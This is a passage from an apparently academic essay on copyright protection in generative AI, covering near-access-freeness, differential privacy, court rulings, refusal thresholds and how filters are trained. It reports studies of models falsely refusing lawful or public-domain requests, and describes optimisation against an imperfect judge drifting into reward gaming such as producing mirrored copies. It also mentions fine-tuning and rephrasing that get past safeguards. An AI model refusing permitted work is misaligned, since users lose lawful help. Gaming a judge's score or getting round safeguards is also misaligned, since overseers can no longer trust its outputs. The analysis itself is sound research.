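Cohen calls a training method tainted if one fixed user procedure can extract protected expression from the model, whatever dataset it was trained on. For every dataset *D* and every work *w* in it, the procedure receives only the ideas of *w* and, with probability above 0.99, outputs something substantially similar to a work in *D*. Because the procedure doesn't depend on the dataset, the user can't have supplied the wording of the works in it. Both of Cohen's constructions are tainted. He accepts that NAF may still be useful in many ordinary situations, but he thinks a definition of copyright protection has to exclude tainted models.

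### The clean room

Lawyers use the term "clean room" for an arrangement like Altai's, in which programmers rewrite code without seeing the original. Cohen bases his own definition on the clean room. He applies it to the work a person finishes with a model's help, after any number of prompts and edits.

For each protected work *c*, Cohen compares the real world with an imaginary clean room. In the real world, the developer trains the model on the whole dataset. In the clean room, the developer removes *c* and everything that stems from it, such as copies, translations and parodies, before training. The same person then uses each model in the same way.

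- A user is **β-blameless** if, in the clean room for any protected work *c*, she has at most a probability β of producing something substantially similar to *c* or to a protected work that the full dataset gives no access to. This must be true even if she has read those works herself.
- A training method is **(κ, β)-clean** if every β-blameless user has at most a probability κ of producing, in the real world, something substantially similar to any protected work.

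This excludes tainted training. Someone who knows only the ideas of *The Cold Lighthouse* is blameless, because she would almost never reproduce its text in the clean room, but a tainted model would lead her to copy it in the real world. Cohen's proof assumes that the same ideas can be expressed in many dissimilar ways, which is realistic for picture books but not for sweepstakes rules, where the idea may merge with its expression.

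### Differential privacy and golden datasets

Cohen proves that one existing kind of training can meet his definition. Differential privacy is a mathematical property that statisticians use to hide whether any one person's record is in a dataset, usually by adding random noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by a single item. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

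Pr[Train(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[Train(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one item hardly changes which model the developer is likely to get. This limit applies to the model as a whole, so it holds no matter how many prompts a user tries.

Differential privacy protects one item at a time, so it helps little if a thousand items contain the same drawing. Cohen therefore requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item stems from any given protected work. It may include the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of that cover, but not both. The *Mona Lisa* is in the public domain, so the dataset may include any number of parodies of it, provided they don't share protected material with one another.

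Let *N* be the number of protected works to which the dataset gives access. Cohen's theorem is that differentially private training on a golden dataset is (κ, β)-clean whenever

κ ≥ (*e*^ε *N* + 1)β + *N*δ.

The proof relies on the fact that removing everything that stems from one work *c* changes at most one item in a golden dataset. Differential privacy therefore limits a blameless user's real chance of copying *c* to *e*^ε β + δ. Adding this up for all *N* works gives every term of the formula except one β, which covers protected works to which the dataset gives no access.

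Cohen illustrates the formula with ε = 5 and *N* = 200,000, which multiply β by about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one-in-ten risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ if δ is ignored. A novelist like Stephen King might want a one-in-a-billion risk, which requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ for these two cases, but his formula produces the smaller numbers. He guesses that a careful user could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but 10⁻⁶ is too large to guarantee anything, even for the wedding toast.

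The theorem is probably too pessimistic because it adds up the risk over all 200,000 works, including the risk of producing the Cat in the Hat when the user asks for a realistic bird. Cohen suggests counting only works that share the user's ideas. If there were 50 of those, a β of about 10⁻⁵ would be enough for the person writing the toast.

Nobody can measure β for a real person, and Cohen admits he has no good argument that people can keep it low. He relies mainly on the observation that people constantly see protected works without copying them.

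### Deciding which works derive from which

To build a golden dataset, someone has to identify every item that contains protected expression from the same work. Removing identical files is not enough. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) shows this with Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of Prince. Goldsmith allowed Andy Warhol to use the photograph as a reference for one illustration, but he made sixteen works from it. If a developer deleted the photograph but trained on Warhol's portraits, the model might still reproduce Goldsmith's protected expression, even if the portraits themselves were fair use.

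NAF has the same difficulty, since a "safe" model trained on Warhol's prints can still reproduce expression from Goldsmith's photograph. Training only on openly licensed data does not solve the problem either, because a licensed adaptation can contain expression from an unlicensed original, as Cohen notes.

Suppose a developer has both *The Cold Lighthouse* and *Hot Seat*. A golden dataset can contain both if the film took only ideas from the book, but only one if it took protected expression. The developer therefore has to decide whether the sequence of burning chairs is an idea or expression, the same question on which judges in New York and jurors in California could disagree. Because the mathematics doesn't define similarity, the developer has to make this decision about the training data instead of the model's outputs.

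The method also requires many decisions. A dataset of 50,000 items has about 1.25 billion pairs, and two items may both derive from a third work that isn't in the dataset. Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is hopeless. He suggests using the method for fine-tuning, or paying for new work whose sources are known.

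Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping items by content or author to keep related works together. If a work appears in up to *m* items, they can also split the data into *m* + 1 parts, so that at least one part doesn't contain the work. This would be manageable for a poem in three anthologies, but Snoopy might appear in 10,000 pictures, which would require 10,001 models, each trained on a tiny fraction of the data.

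A developer still benefits from making the decision earlier. She can take months over it and ask experts, whereas an output filter has to produce a result immediately. If she isn't sure whether the film derives from the book, she can leave one of them out, which reduces her training data but doesn't require refusing any user's request. If she misses some connections, Cohen's guarantee still covers the works that appear only once.

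### Objections from copyright law

Even a perfect dataset would not give the developer a defence in court. Lee and colleagues object that NAF is based on a misunderstanding of what access means in copyright law. Someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that she would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Independent creation is a defence for a poet who never saw the other poem, but not for a developer whose model trained on it, even if another model could have produced the same lines.

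Cohen agrees that the defence would fail. In his view, NAF is useful only because it makes similar outputs less likely. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (Chiba-Okabe, 2024) also distinguishes predicting infringement from judging it. A developer can use the bound to estimate how often a model will produce something too similar, but a court can compare the actual output with the original, so the rarity of such outputs is irrelevant to its decision.

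NAF could affect one thing in court, which is how far a close resemblance proves that the developer trained on the work. If *a* is the court's belief in access before it considers the resemblance, Chiba-Okabe shows that its belief afterwards can be at most

2^*k* *a* / (1 + *a*(2^*k* − 1)).

With *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the belief can rise to at most two-thirds. But if training records show that the work was in the data, *a* is already 1 and the formula makes no difference. The developer therefore benefits most when nobody can find out what the training data contained, which Chiba-Okabe considers ethically questionable.

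Lee and colleagues also argue that nobody can guarantee that a particular output is lawful as long as substantial similarity has no formal definition. That is correct, and the NAF inequality doesn't contradict it, because the inequality limits how often similar outputs appear. A court would still have to judge each one.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues object more broadly that privacy and copyright have different purposes. Privacy protections are meant to prevent a record from having any noticeable influence, while copyright encourages later authors to use the facts, ideas and methods in earlier works, and sometimes allows them to use protected expression. In 1994, the Supreme Court accepted that 2 Live Crew's version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use as a parody. A model never trained on Orbison's song would be very unlikely to write that parody, so a model with a small *k*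 would also be unlikely to write it.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that a developer can't fix this for one song alone by giving its safe model access to the song and letting that model use only what the law allows. The real model must also stay close to the safe models for every other protected work, and if any of those does not use Orbison's song, the parody remains unlikely. NAF can even rule out a program that always prints the same original poem, regardless of its training data, because the safe models would hardly ever print that poem.

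Vyas and colleagues cite the difference between copyright and privacy as a reason to prefer NAF to differential privacy. A few bits can reveal a medical diagnosis, but reproducing a protected passage takes many more, so a copyright safeguard can allow more influence. Cohen agrees that copyright can't be reduced to privacy and says that neither he nor Vyas and colleagues ever claimed it could. He is looking for conditions that are sufficient to prevent copying. They can be stricter than necessary, since later researchers can relax them, but they fail if they are too lenient.

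That reply is convincing for a user who mainly wants to avoid a lawsuit. It is less helpful to a developer who also wants to avoid refusing lawful requests, because Cohen's definition doesn't limit how many lawful outputs the model loses. A training method that always returned the same useless model could satisfy it. Vyas and colleagues do limit the loss of quality, since their combined model is never further from either of the two original models than those are from each other. But this distance measures the overall change in the outputs, which could be small even if the model stopped producing parodies entirely.

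### Testing whether the model itself is a copy

Both NAF and Cohen's definition concern a model's outputs. *The Access–Similarity Lens* (Saha, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model's weights could themselves count as a copy of a protected work. The same four researchers had already worked on a similar framework in *GenAI Copyright Evidence with Operational Meaning*, which applied the similarity requirement to outputs.

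The Lens turns access and similarity into two games between a developer and a copyright owner. In the access game, the developer flips a coin to decide whether the training data includes items that contain the owner's protected expression. The owner examines the model and guesses whether those items were included. The developer's guarantee limits how often the owner can detect real use without making too many false accusations. In the similarity game, the owner tries to reconstruct the work from the model using limited information, such as a caption. The guarantee limits the owner's chance of producing a result within a chosen distance of the original.

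An owner can test these guarantees, which she cannot do with β-blamelessness. She can show that a guarantee is false by finding an attack that succeeds more often than the developer's figures allow. Saha and colleagues prove that differential privacy is enough to provide the guarantees in both games. They also prove that for any *k* above zero, some *k*-NAF model lets an attacker detect that a particular work was in the training data and reconstruct it exactly.

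In their experiments, they fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on abstracts of mathematics papers and on writing prompts, and Stable Diffusion on Pokémon pictures and photographs from the web, then ran known attacks on each model. CP-*k* hardly reduced the attacks' success, even with stricter settings, while differential privacy reduced it substantially. Differential privacy also reduced quality somewhat. With ε = 5, one automatic quality score for the Pokémon pictures fell from 0.812 to 0.729, compared with 0.799 for CP-*k*.

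The access results are not a fair criticism of Vyas and colleagues, who acknowledge that their model may contain a full description of its training data. The reconstruction results are a stronger criticism, because NAF was meant to prevent copies.

The tests also show more protection than the theory guarantees. Differential privacy limits the owner's detection rate to *e*^ε times her rate of false accusations, plus δ. With ε = 5 and a false-accusation rate of 1 percent, the limit is about 148 percent, so it rules nothing out. Differential privacy reduced the success of these attacks, but a better attack might succeed much more often. Saha and colleagues also set δ to 10⁻⁵, which would make the guarantee in Cohen's theorem worthless for any dataset with 100,000 or more protected works.

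The similarity game requires choosing a distance measure and a threshold. Saha and colleagues use ROUGE-L and a measure of shared meaning for text, and CLIP and a perceptual measure for images. Their experiments therefore rely on the proxies that NAF was meant to avoid, and share their weaknesses.

The legal premise is disputed too. Lee and colleagues set out the theory behind it, that a model is an infringing copy of every work it can generate, whether or not anyone asks for that work. Haviv and colleagues want researchers to look for harm in outputs instead of treating memorisation as the problem. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) suggests that an ideal copyright law would cover only copies that reach people. Such a law would not cover the model itself but would still cover outputs substantially similar to a protected work.

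*DCS* (2026) uses a form of differential privacy to detect infringement after the fact, by measuring how much a model's answers to a prompt depend on a single training item related to the prompt. If the dependence is small enough, the item counts as "non-infringed", while infringed items are supposed to exceed the limit. The objection by Elkin-Koren and colleagues applies directly to this test, because an answer can depend heavily on a work without taking anything that copyright protects. If only one newspaper reported a fire, a model's summary of the fire would depend almost entirely on that report, even if it repeated only the facts.

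## From a finding of similarity to a decision to refuse

Suppose a developer had a program that could compare any output with any reference work and always match the courts' judgments about whether the two were substantially similar. She still could not use its results as a refusal target, because many outputs that are substantially similar to a protected work are lawful.

For example, four people might ask a chatbot to print the same page of *The Cold Lighthouse*: the author, who has lost her file; a theatre director who has bought the stage rights; a critic who is reviewing the book; and a pirate who plans to sell copies. The detector would return the same result each time because the output is the same, but only the pirate would clearly infringe.

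Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* that similar outputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Google stored exact copies of web pages to improve its search engine but won *Field v. Google*, partly because it followed the industry's standard way of letting site owners opt out. Conversely, a developer might infringe by copying books into a training set even if the model never repeats a line of them.

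### What a court has and a filter lacks

| | In court | In an output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reference work | The owner names it. | The system has to find it. |
| Parties | Both sides give evidence and challenge each other's. | Only the user is present. |
| Permission | The parties produce contracts and witnesses. | The user may claim to have permission. |
| Purpose | The judge can see what the defendant did with the copy. | The user hasn't done anything with it yet. |
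| Time | Months or years | Usually seconds |

A chatbot could ask users why they want a copyrighted page, but a pirate can claim to be the author, and the real author isn't there to contradict him. Lying about this in court would be risky. Wei and colleagues note that American judges may also consider a defendant's good faith when deciding fair use.

Even a work's copyright status can depend on facts outside its text. *SHIELD* (2024), a study of copyright safeguards for language models, lists the publication date, the author's nationality and lifespan, and whether the copyright was renewed. Suppose two novels were published in New York in 1950, and only one publisher renewed the copyright. American copyright protects the renewed novel until the end of 2045, while the other has been free to copy since the late 1970s.

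### Quotation and pastiche in Europe

European copyright law has a list of specific exceptions, including one for quotation, instead of a general fair-use defence. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, explain that quotation marks are not enough and that the person quoting has to use the passage in a new text, for example to support an assertion or to compare it with their own ideas. The fifteen words of "Männer" that ChatGPT recited in the Munich case could therefore be lawful in an essay about the song, although a word-matching filter would find the same fifteen words in the essay as in ChatGPT's output.

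Another exception covers pastiche, which the EU's Court of Justice defined on April 14, 2026, in a case known as *Pelham II*. In 1997 the producers of the hip-hop song "Nur mir" looped about two seconds of rhythm from the 1977 track "Metall auf Metall" by the German band Kraftwerk. Kraftwerk's founders sued, and the dispute has lasted more than twenty years.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026) defines a pastiche as a creation that evokes an existing work, is noticeably different from it, and uses some of its characteristic protected elements to engage in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. The dialogue can be a tribute, an open imitation of style, or humorous or critical engagement. Concealed imitation and plagiarism do not qualify. The German Federal Court of Justice still has to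 apply this definition to "Nur mir". Its decision will cover only uses since June 7, 2021, when the exception took effect in Germany, so using the same two seconds could be unlawful before that date and lawful after it.

Even a perfect similarity detector could not tell pastiche from plagiarism. In 2019, the Court of Justice ruled that a sample altered until listeners can't recognise it does not infringe a record producer's rights. But a pastiche has to be recognisable, so the detector would flag both. Distinguishing them requires judging whether the borrowing is open and what the new work does with it.

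The ruling does make one part of this judgment easier to automate. It is enough that a person who knows the earlier work, and has the necessary understanding, would recognise the pastiche, so nobody has to prove what the artist intended. A developer could ask a judge model to play that person. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* contrasts this test with the one for quotation, which requires a specific communicative purpose. It also suggests that every parody may now count as a pastiche, in which case a filter would not need to tell the two apart.

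But Wolters Kluwer also describes the dialogue requirement as open-ended and dependent on the facts. Much of the dialogue may come from what a user adds later. A picture of an old man burning his chairs could be a plain copy from *The Cold Lighthouse*, or part of a comic about heating bills that openly refers to the book. The filter runs before the user has written the comic. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) points out that the informed observer appears to be a new legal figure, so courts have little experience of what this person would recognise.

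### Fair use after *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, issued what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The start-up ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. For training data, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and several passages from court opinions. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion.

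The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the questions and the original opinions. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so different from the opinion, that he thought no reasonable juror could deny the copying. ROSS did not dispute the copying on appeal. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because it had used them for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

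An output filter could not have prevented this infringement, because the copying took place during training and ROSS's search engine showed users only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training* reports that the judges at the hearing asked what ROSS copied, why, and whether its product competed with the original. A similarity detector helps answer only the first of these questions.

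The ruling does not settle how the law treats generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system did not create new expression, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test her reasoning in pending generative-AI cases. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the ruling threatens the defendants in those cases. He was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. That objection has some force, since Westlaw's editors generally follow the language of the opinions they summarize and there may be few other ways to state a point of law briefly.

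In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the best-known trial-court decision, the outcome depended on how Anthropic had obtained its books. The judge found that training on purchased books was fair use but did not extend that finding to books downloaded from pirate sites (*Market Design for AI*, 2026). A model's output would not show where the developer got the books.

### The threshold for refusing

A developer who can't find out all these facts can still estimate how likely an output is to infringe. Let *p* be that probability, given everything the system has to go on. Let *C_f* be the cost of a false refusal and *C_m* the cost of a missed infringement. If the system refuses, the output was lawful with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C_f*. If it allows the output, the expected cost is *pC_m*. Refusing is cheaper when

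*pC_m* > (1 − *p*)*C_f*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_f* / (*C_f* + *C_m*).

If a missed infringement and a false refusal are equally harmful, the system should refuse when infringement is more likely than not. If a missed infringement is nine times as harmful, the system should refuse whenever the probability of infringement is above 10 percent. Cohen accepts that no formula can capture the whole of copyright law and concludes that "we must choose how to err," which here means deciding how much weight to give each mistake.

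A similarity score is not the same as *p*. Suppose that 60 percent of people who request a recognisable passage have permission or a valid exception. Then *p* is only 0.4, even if the detector is certain that the output is substantially similar.

The probability also depends on how common infringement is to begin with. As an illustration, suppose that one output in 1,000 infringes, and that a detector is right 92 percent of the time on both infringing and lawful outputs. Out of a million outputs, the results would be:

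| | Refused | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringing | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Lawful | 79,920 | 919,080 | 999,000 |

Only 920 of the 80,840 refusals, or 1.1 percent, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only 8 percent of lawful outputs, but lawful outputs outnumber infringing ones 999 to 1. Refusing everything it flags would make sense only if a missed infringement did at least 87 times as much harm as a false refusal. For half the refusals to be correct, the detector would have to catch the same number of infringements and be right on 99.9 percent of lawful outputs.

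The developer could send the flagged outputs to a second detector that is also right 92 percent of the time. If the two made mistakes independently, 11.7 percent of the remaining refusals would be correct, and the number of missed infringements would rise from 80 to about 154. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both detectors could wrongly flag a lawful character who looks like Mario.

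Applying the detector only where infringement is common may help more. If half the answers to requests for complete song lyrics would infringe, 92 percent of the same detector's refusals would be correct. So a developer can reasonably use a strict rule for lyrics and a lenient one for requests for original stories.

### Who pays for each mistake

A false refusal mostly harms the user, who loses a lawful quotation or parody, and anyone who would have read it. The developer loses some goodwill and perhaps a customer. A missed infringement harms the copyright owner, and the developer may have to pay damages. The developer sets the threshold for refusal, but its losses from either error can be very different from everyone else's.

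Suppose a false refusal costs the user $1 and the developer 5 cents, while a missed infringement costs the copyright owner $20, which she recovers from the developer. If everyone's losses count, an output should be refused when its probability of infringing exceeds 1.05 / 21.05, or about 5 percent. If only the developer's losses count, the threshold is 0.05 / 20.05, or about 0.25 percent. The flagged outputs in the earlier example infringe 1.1 percent of the time, so refusing them would save the developer money but increase total losses.

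The developer can also be too lenient. If owners discover only one infringement in 100, each infringement costs the developer an average of 20 cents, and its refusal threshold rises to 20 percent. It would then allow outputs with a 15 percent chance of infringing, and the owners would bear the loss.

Video platforms have made both kinds of mistake. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) describes how they first left infringing uploads online and then, to avoid lawsuits, removed too much. Filters such as YouTube's Content ID are supposed to allow for fair use and other exceptions but often don't.

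An AI developer might also refuse a doubtful output to protect its right to train the model at all. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks that safeguards which prevent infringing outputs can strengthen a developer's fair-use defence for training, because they affect how courts weigh the amount taken. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) warns that safeguards that were adequate when a developer adopted them may fail against newer attacks.

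### How often models refuse

To measure false refusals, researchers have to include works that anyone may copy. Mueller and colleagues asked seven language models for long passages from twenty copyrighted and twenty public-domain books. They counted a match of more than 160 characters with a copyrighted book as a presumed infringement, and labelled a sample of the answers by hand. The table gives the share of answers with each kind of error.

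| Model | Missed infringements | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7% | 18–19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 35–91% |
| Llama 2 | 9% | 10–12% |

GPT-3.5 rarely reproduced a copyrighted book, but it also refused many requests for public-domain ones. Its range is wide probably because the result depends on whether refusals that don't mention copyright are counted. GPT-4 distinguished the two kinds of book much better, reproducing an average of about 33,000 characters from each public-domain book and 775 from each copyrighted one. But its output sometimes included the correct publication date of an old book, followed by a claim that the book was still under copyright. Llama 2 had fewer false refusals than GPT-4 but often invented passages instead.

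The 160-character limit comes from a German law on platforms where users upload content. Below that length, and under certain other conditions, the law presumes that a use is permitted. Losing this presumption doesn't make a longer use unlawful. Shorter passages can still infringe, as the Munich court later found with the verse from "Männer". The models are from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

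*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) tested what models do when the user supplies the protected text. The study gave twelve models pictures of pages from books, news articles, lyrics and software documentation, and asked them to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text. It used 50,000 combinations of request and material, some with a copyright notice and some without. An earlier study of text-only models, *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024), used 43,200 samples. The table shows refusal rates in percent for four of the twelve models in the 2025 study.

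| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate | Average, no notice | Average, detailed notice in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.7 | 52.8 | 7.8 | 95.4 | 61.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.3 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 11.8 | 22.2 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The first four columns cover material without a copyright notice. Adding a notice raised Claude's refusal rate the most, although a work doesn't need one for copyright to protect it.

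Xu and colleagues treat the low refusal rates as poor compliance, but refusing some of these requests would have been a mistake. One of their "infringing" requests asks only for the first sentence of a page the user has supplied. Someone might also want a translation just to read a letter or manual in her own language. Xu and colleagues say they are not applying a strict legal definition of infringement, so GPT-4o's 95 percent refusal rate for translation doesn't show that it follows the law better than Claude.

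They also built a safeguard called CopyGuard, which looks for a copyright notice and, if there is none, searches the web for the work and its copyright status. It also checks whether the user wants to redistribute the text. If the work is protected and the request looks risky, CopyGuard warns the model and suggests an alternative, such as a summary. With CopyGuard, average refusal rates for material without a notice rose to 77 percent for GPT-4o, 64 percent for Claude and 62 percent for Gemini.

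Xu and colleagues report no false refusals in 80 requests involving uncopyrighted material, and none in another 80 that they considered lawful, such as requests for summaries. These figures are for LLaVA-1.5, a small model that also refused none of these requests without CopyGuard. Zero errors in 80 requests is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3.7 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, which would mean about 37,000 false refusals per million lawful requests.

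Hui and colleagues had AI agents choose between public-domain and commercial stock pictures, with evidence of copyright status available. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, the eleven models chose a commercial picture in roughly 38 to 50 percent of tasks, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. When the user told them to respect copyright, the rate fell to between 10 and 25 percent. Human volunteers improved more, from about 36 percent to almost zero.

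When the user told the agents not to worry about licences, the rate for Llama 4 Scout rose from 50 to 66 percent. The rate for Claude 4.5 Opus fell from about 38 to 21 percent, perhaps because the instruction raised the issue of copyright.

Hui and colleagues then examined 100 of the wrong choices. In about 45, the agent had never opened the file information containing the copyright notice. In about 25, it had read the notice and chosen the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed the user had already bought the rights to anything in the project folder. That assumption would often be correct in a real company, but Hui and colleagues counted these choices as errors because the agent had no evidence of a licence.

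*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen image generators in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. All eleven commercial models refused some prompts, at widely varying rates, and they let logos through most often. Every model readily produced recognisable characters, people or logos. Hoag and colleagues, who work for Sony, emphasise that a recognisable image is not necessarily infringing. Their list includes Mickey Mouse, whose original 1928 version entered the public domain in the United States in 2024, so refusing to draw that version would be a false refusal.

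*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested harmless prompts in nine categories, including copyright. Across the categories, the systems that best avoided harmful pictures also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.898. The system around a model can matter as much as the model. DALL-E 3 refused 7.5 percent of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy through its programming interface, but 88 percent through the ChatGPT website. Cheng and colleagues selected prompts likely to cause refusals, so these rates are higher than ordinary users would see.

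### Training a model on the target

A developer can adjust a filter by changing its threshold. If she instead trains the model on the refusal target, the target's mistakes become part of the model's behaviour and are harder to correct.

The simplest method is supervised training, in which the developer collects requests and writes the answers the model should give, including refusals. If the critic and the pirate use the same words to ask for a page of *The Cold Lighthouse*, the model can't learn to treat them differently. Xu and colleagues found that models trained this way to respect copyright often rejected any material they encountered, even for legitimate tasks.

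Preference training uses comparisons between two answers. A common version gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If 70 percent of raters think the chatbot should refuse the critic's request, the refusal gets a reward about 0.85 higher than the quotation. A model trained only to maximise reward would then refuse every time, even though 30 percent of raters disagreed. Developers usually limit how much training can change the model, which reduces this effect.

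Unlearning is meant to make the model unable to reproduce a work, as in the experiment that used PSALM. It would stop the pirate, but also the author, the theatre director and the critic. If the developer later bought a licence, it would have to train the model on the book again. Removing the text is also difficult. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, further training on a small collection can make a model reproduce copyrighted books despite its safeguards, including books by authors whose work is not in that collection.

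A developer can also reward a model for low scores from a judge model. Liu and colleagues did this with CopyJudge. They left the image generator itself unchanged and trained a separate program to choose the random noise from which each picture starts. If *s* is CopyJudge's infringement score, the reward is

*R* = −log(*s*).

Lowering the score from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 0.69 to the reward, and so does lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would treat 0.02 and 0.01 the same. The reward therefore keeps pushing pictures away from the reference work long after they have become acceptable.

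Liu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite prompts repeatedly until CopyJudge's score fell below a threshold. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion when the prompt named a famous cartoon character or artwork. Each cell gives the infringement score, then a measure of how well the picture matched the original prompt.

| Method | Characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.81 / 32.4 | 0.76 / 35.2 |
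| Choosing the noise | 0.67 / 33.2 | 0.67 / 33.5 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.45 / 29.5 | 0.42 / 29.5 |
| Both | 0.35 / 28.7 | 0.35 / 28.8 |

These scores can't show whether the pictures became less infringing, because CopyJudge both guided the changes and graded the results. Most of the artworks are in the public domain, so for those works the method made pictures match the user's request less well without preventing any infringement.

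Optimising against an imperfect judge makes its scores less trustworthy. Suppose each picture's score is its true similarity plus a random error, and the two follow independent bell curves of equal width. If the average score is 0.6 and the system picks a picture that scores 0.2, its true similarity will be about 0.4 on average, so half of the apparent improvement is luck. Systematic errors can be worse. For example, if CopyJudge tended to miss mirror images, training could teach the system to produce mirrored copies.

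Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect outside copyright in 2022. They trained language models to get high scores from small scoring models, which imitated a larger one that stood in for human preferences. Scores from the larger model rose at first, then fell with further training, while scores from the small models kept rising. In copyright, the nearest evidence is the CopyBench result for MemFree, which nearly eliminated word-for-word copying but left the copying of plots unchanged.

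To detect this problem, a developer would need people or a judge not used in training to grade the trained model, and the test would have to include lawful quotations and parodies. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) proposes that developers block "non-parodic imitations" of individual authors, which would require a reliable way to recognise parody. It also warns that users can get around refusals by rephrasing, and that training with rewards may not carry over to every form of imitation.

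### Alternatives to refusing

Rewriting the request gives the user an output, but it may not be what she wanted. Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting prompts reduced false refusals but often changed the prompts' meaning. An artist making a pastiche would lose the recognisable elements that the exception requires. The system should at least tell the user it has changed her request, so that she can object.

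A short quotation preserves the author's exact words, but under European law a chatbot that prints two quoted lines and nothing else probably can't rely on the quotation exception, because there is no new text for the quotation to support. The critic's review could supply that text, so the chatbot would have a stronger claim to the exception if it helped her write the review and quoted the lines there.

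A common fallback is to offer a summary, which Mueller and colleagues regard as lawful because it repeats ideas rather than wording. Summaries are usually safe for news and other factual writing but less certain to be safe for fiction, at least in New York, where Judge Stein allowed the claim over ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* to continue. A brief description of the plot would carry less risk than a detailed retelling.

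A licence solves more of the problem than any of these, because it lets the model provide the actual text and pays the owner. It also gives the developer a record the filter can use, listing which works it may reproduce, in which countries and until when. But no developer can make a deal with every copyright owner, and the licence may not cover what the user does next. The theatre director might be allowed to read the page on her screen but need separate permission to print it in a programme. Musicians face similar limits even after *Pelham II*. Wolters Kluwer expects most to keep licensing samples, partly because distributors generally require them to confirm that they have the necessary rights.

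Wei and colleagues suggest combining technical safeguards with a procedure that lets owners report infringing outputs and have them removed, with legal protection for developers who comply. The agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers already includes a reporting procedure. When an owner reports an output, she identifies the reference work and has a say, but she can do this only after discovering the output.

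With an indemnity, the developer promises to pay if someone sues a customer over the model's output. When Microsoft offered one for its Copilot products in 2023, it required customers to use the built-in filters. An indemnity protects a business that can't check every output, but it doesn't make an infringing output lawful or give the critic the quotation she was refused. It also makes each missed infringement more expensive for the developer, which gives the developer a reason to lower its threshold and refuse more requests.

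## What the copyright case implies for other norms

A developer who has built a copyright filter may next have to make a chatbot honest, or make a hiring program fair to applicants. People usually state these norms as standards too, and a program again needs a test that it can apply immediately. The trouble with copyright suggests a general argument:

1. Under a standard, some verdicts depend on judgments that nobody has made in advance.
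2. A target that a machine can check settles its answers in advance.
3. So the target and the verdicts differ in some cases.
4. Training pushes a model's behaviour toward the cases where they differ.
5. So a model that meets the target does not necessarily comply with the norm.

If every step holds, better similarity scores can't solve the problem in copyright or anywhere else. But several steps hold only under certain conditions, which vary from norm to norm.

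### Open texture

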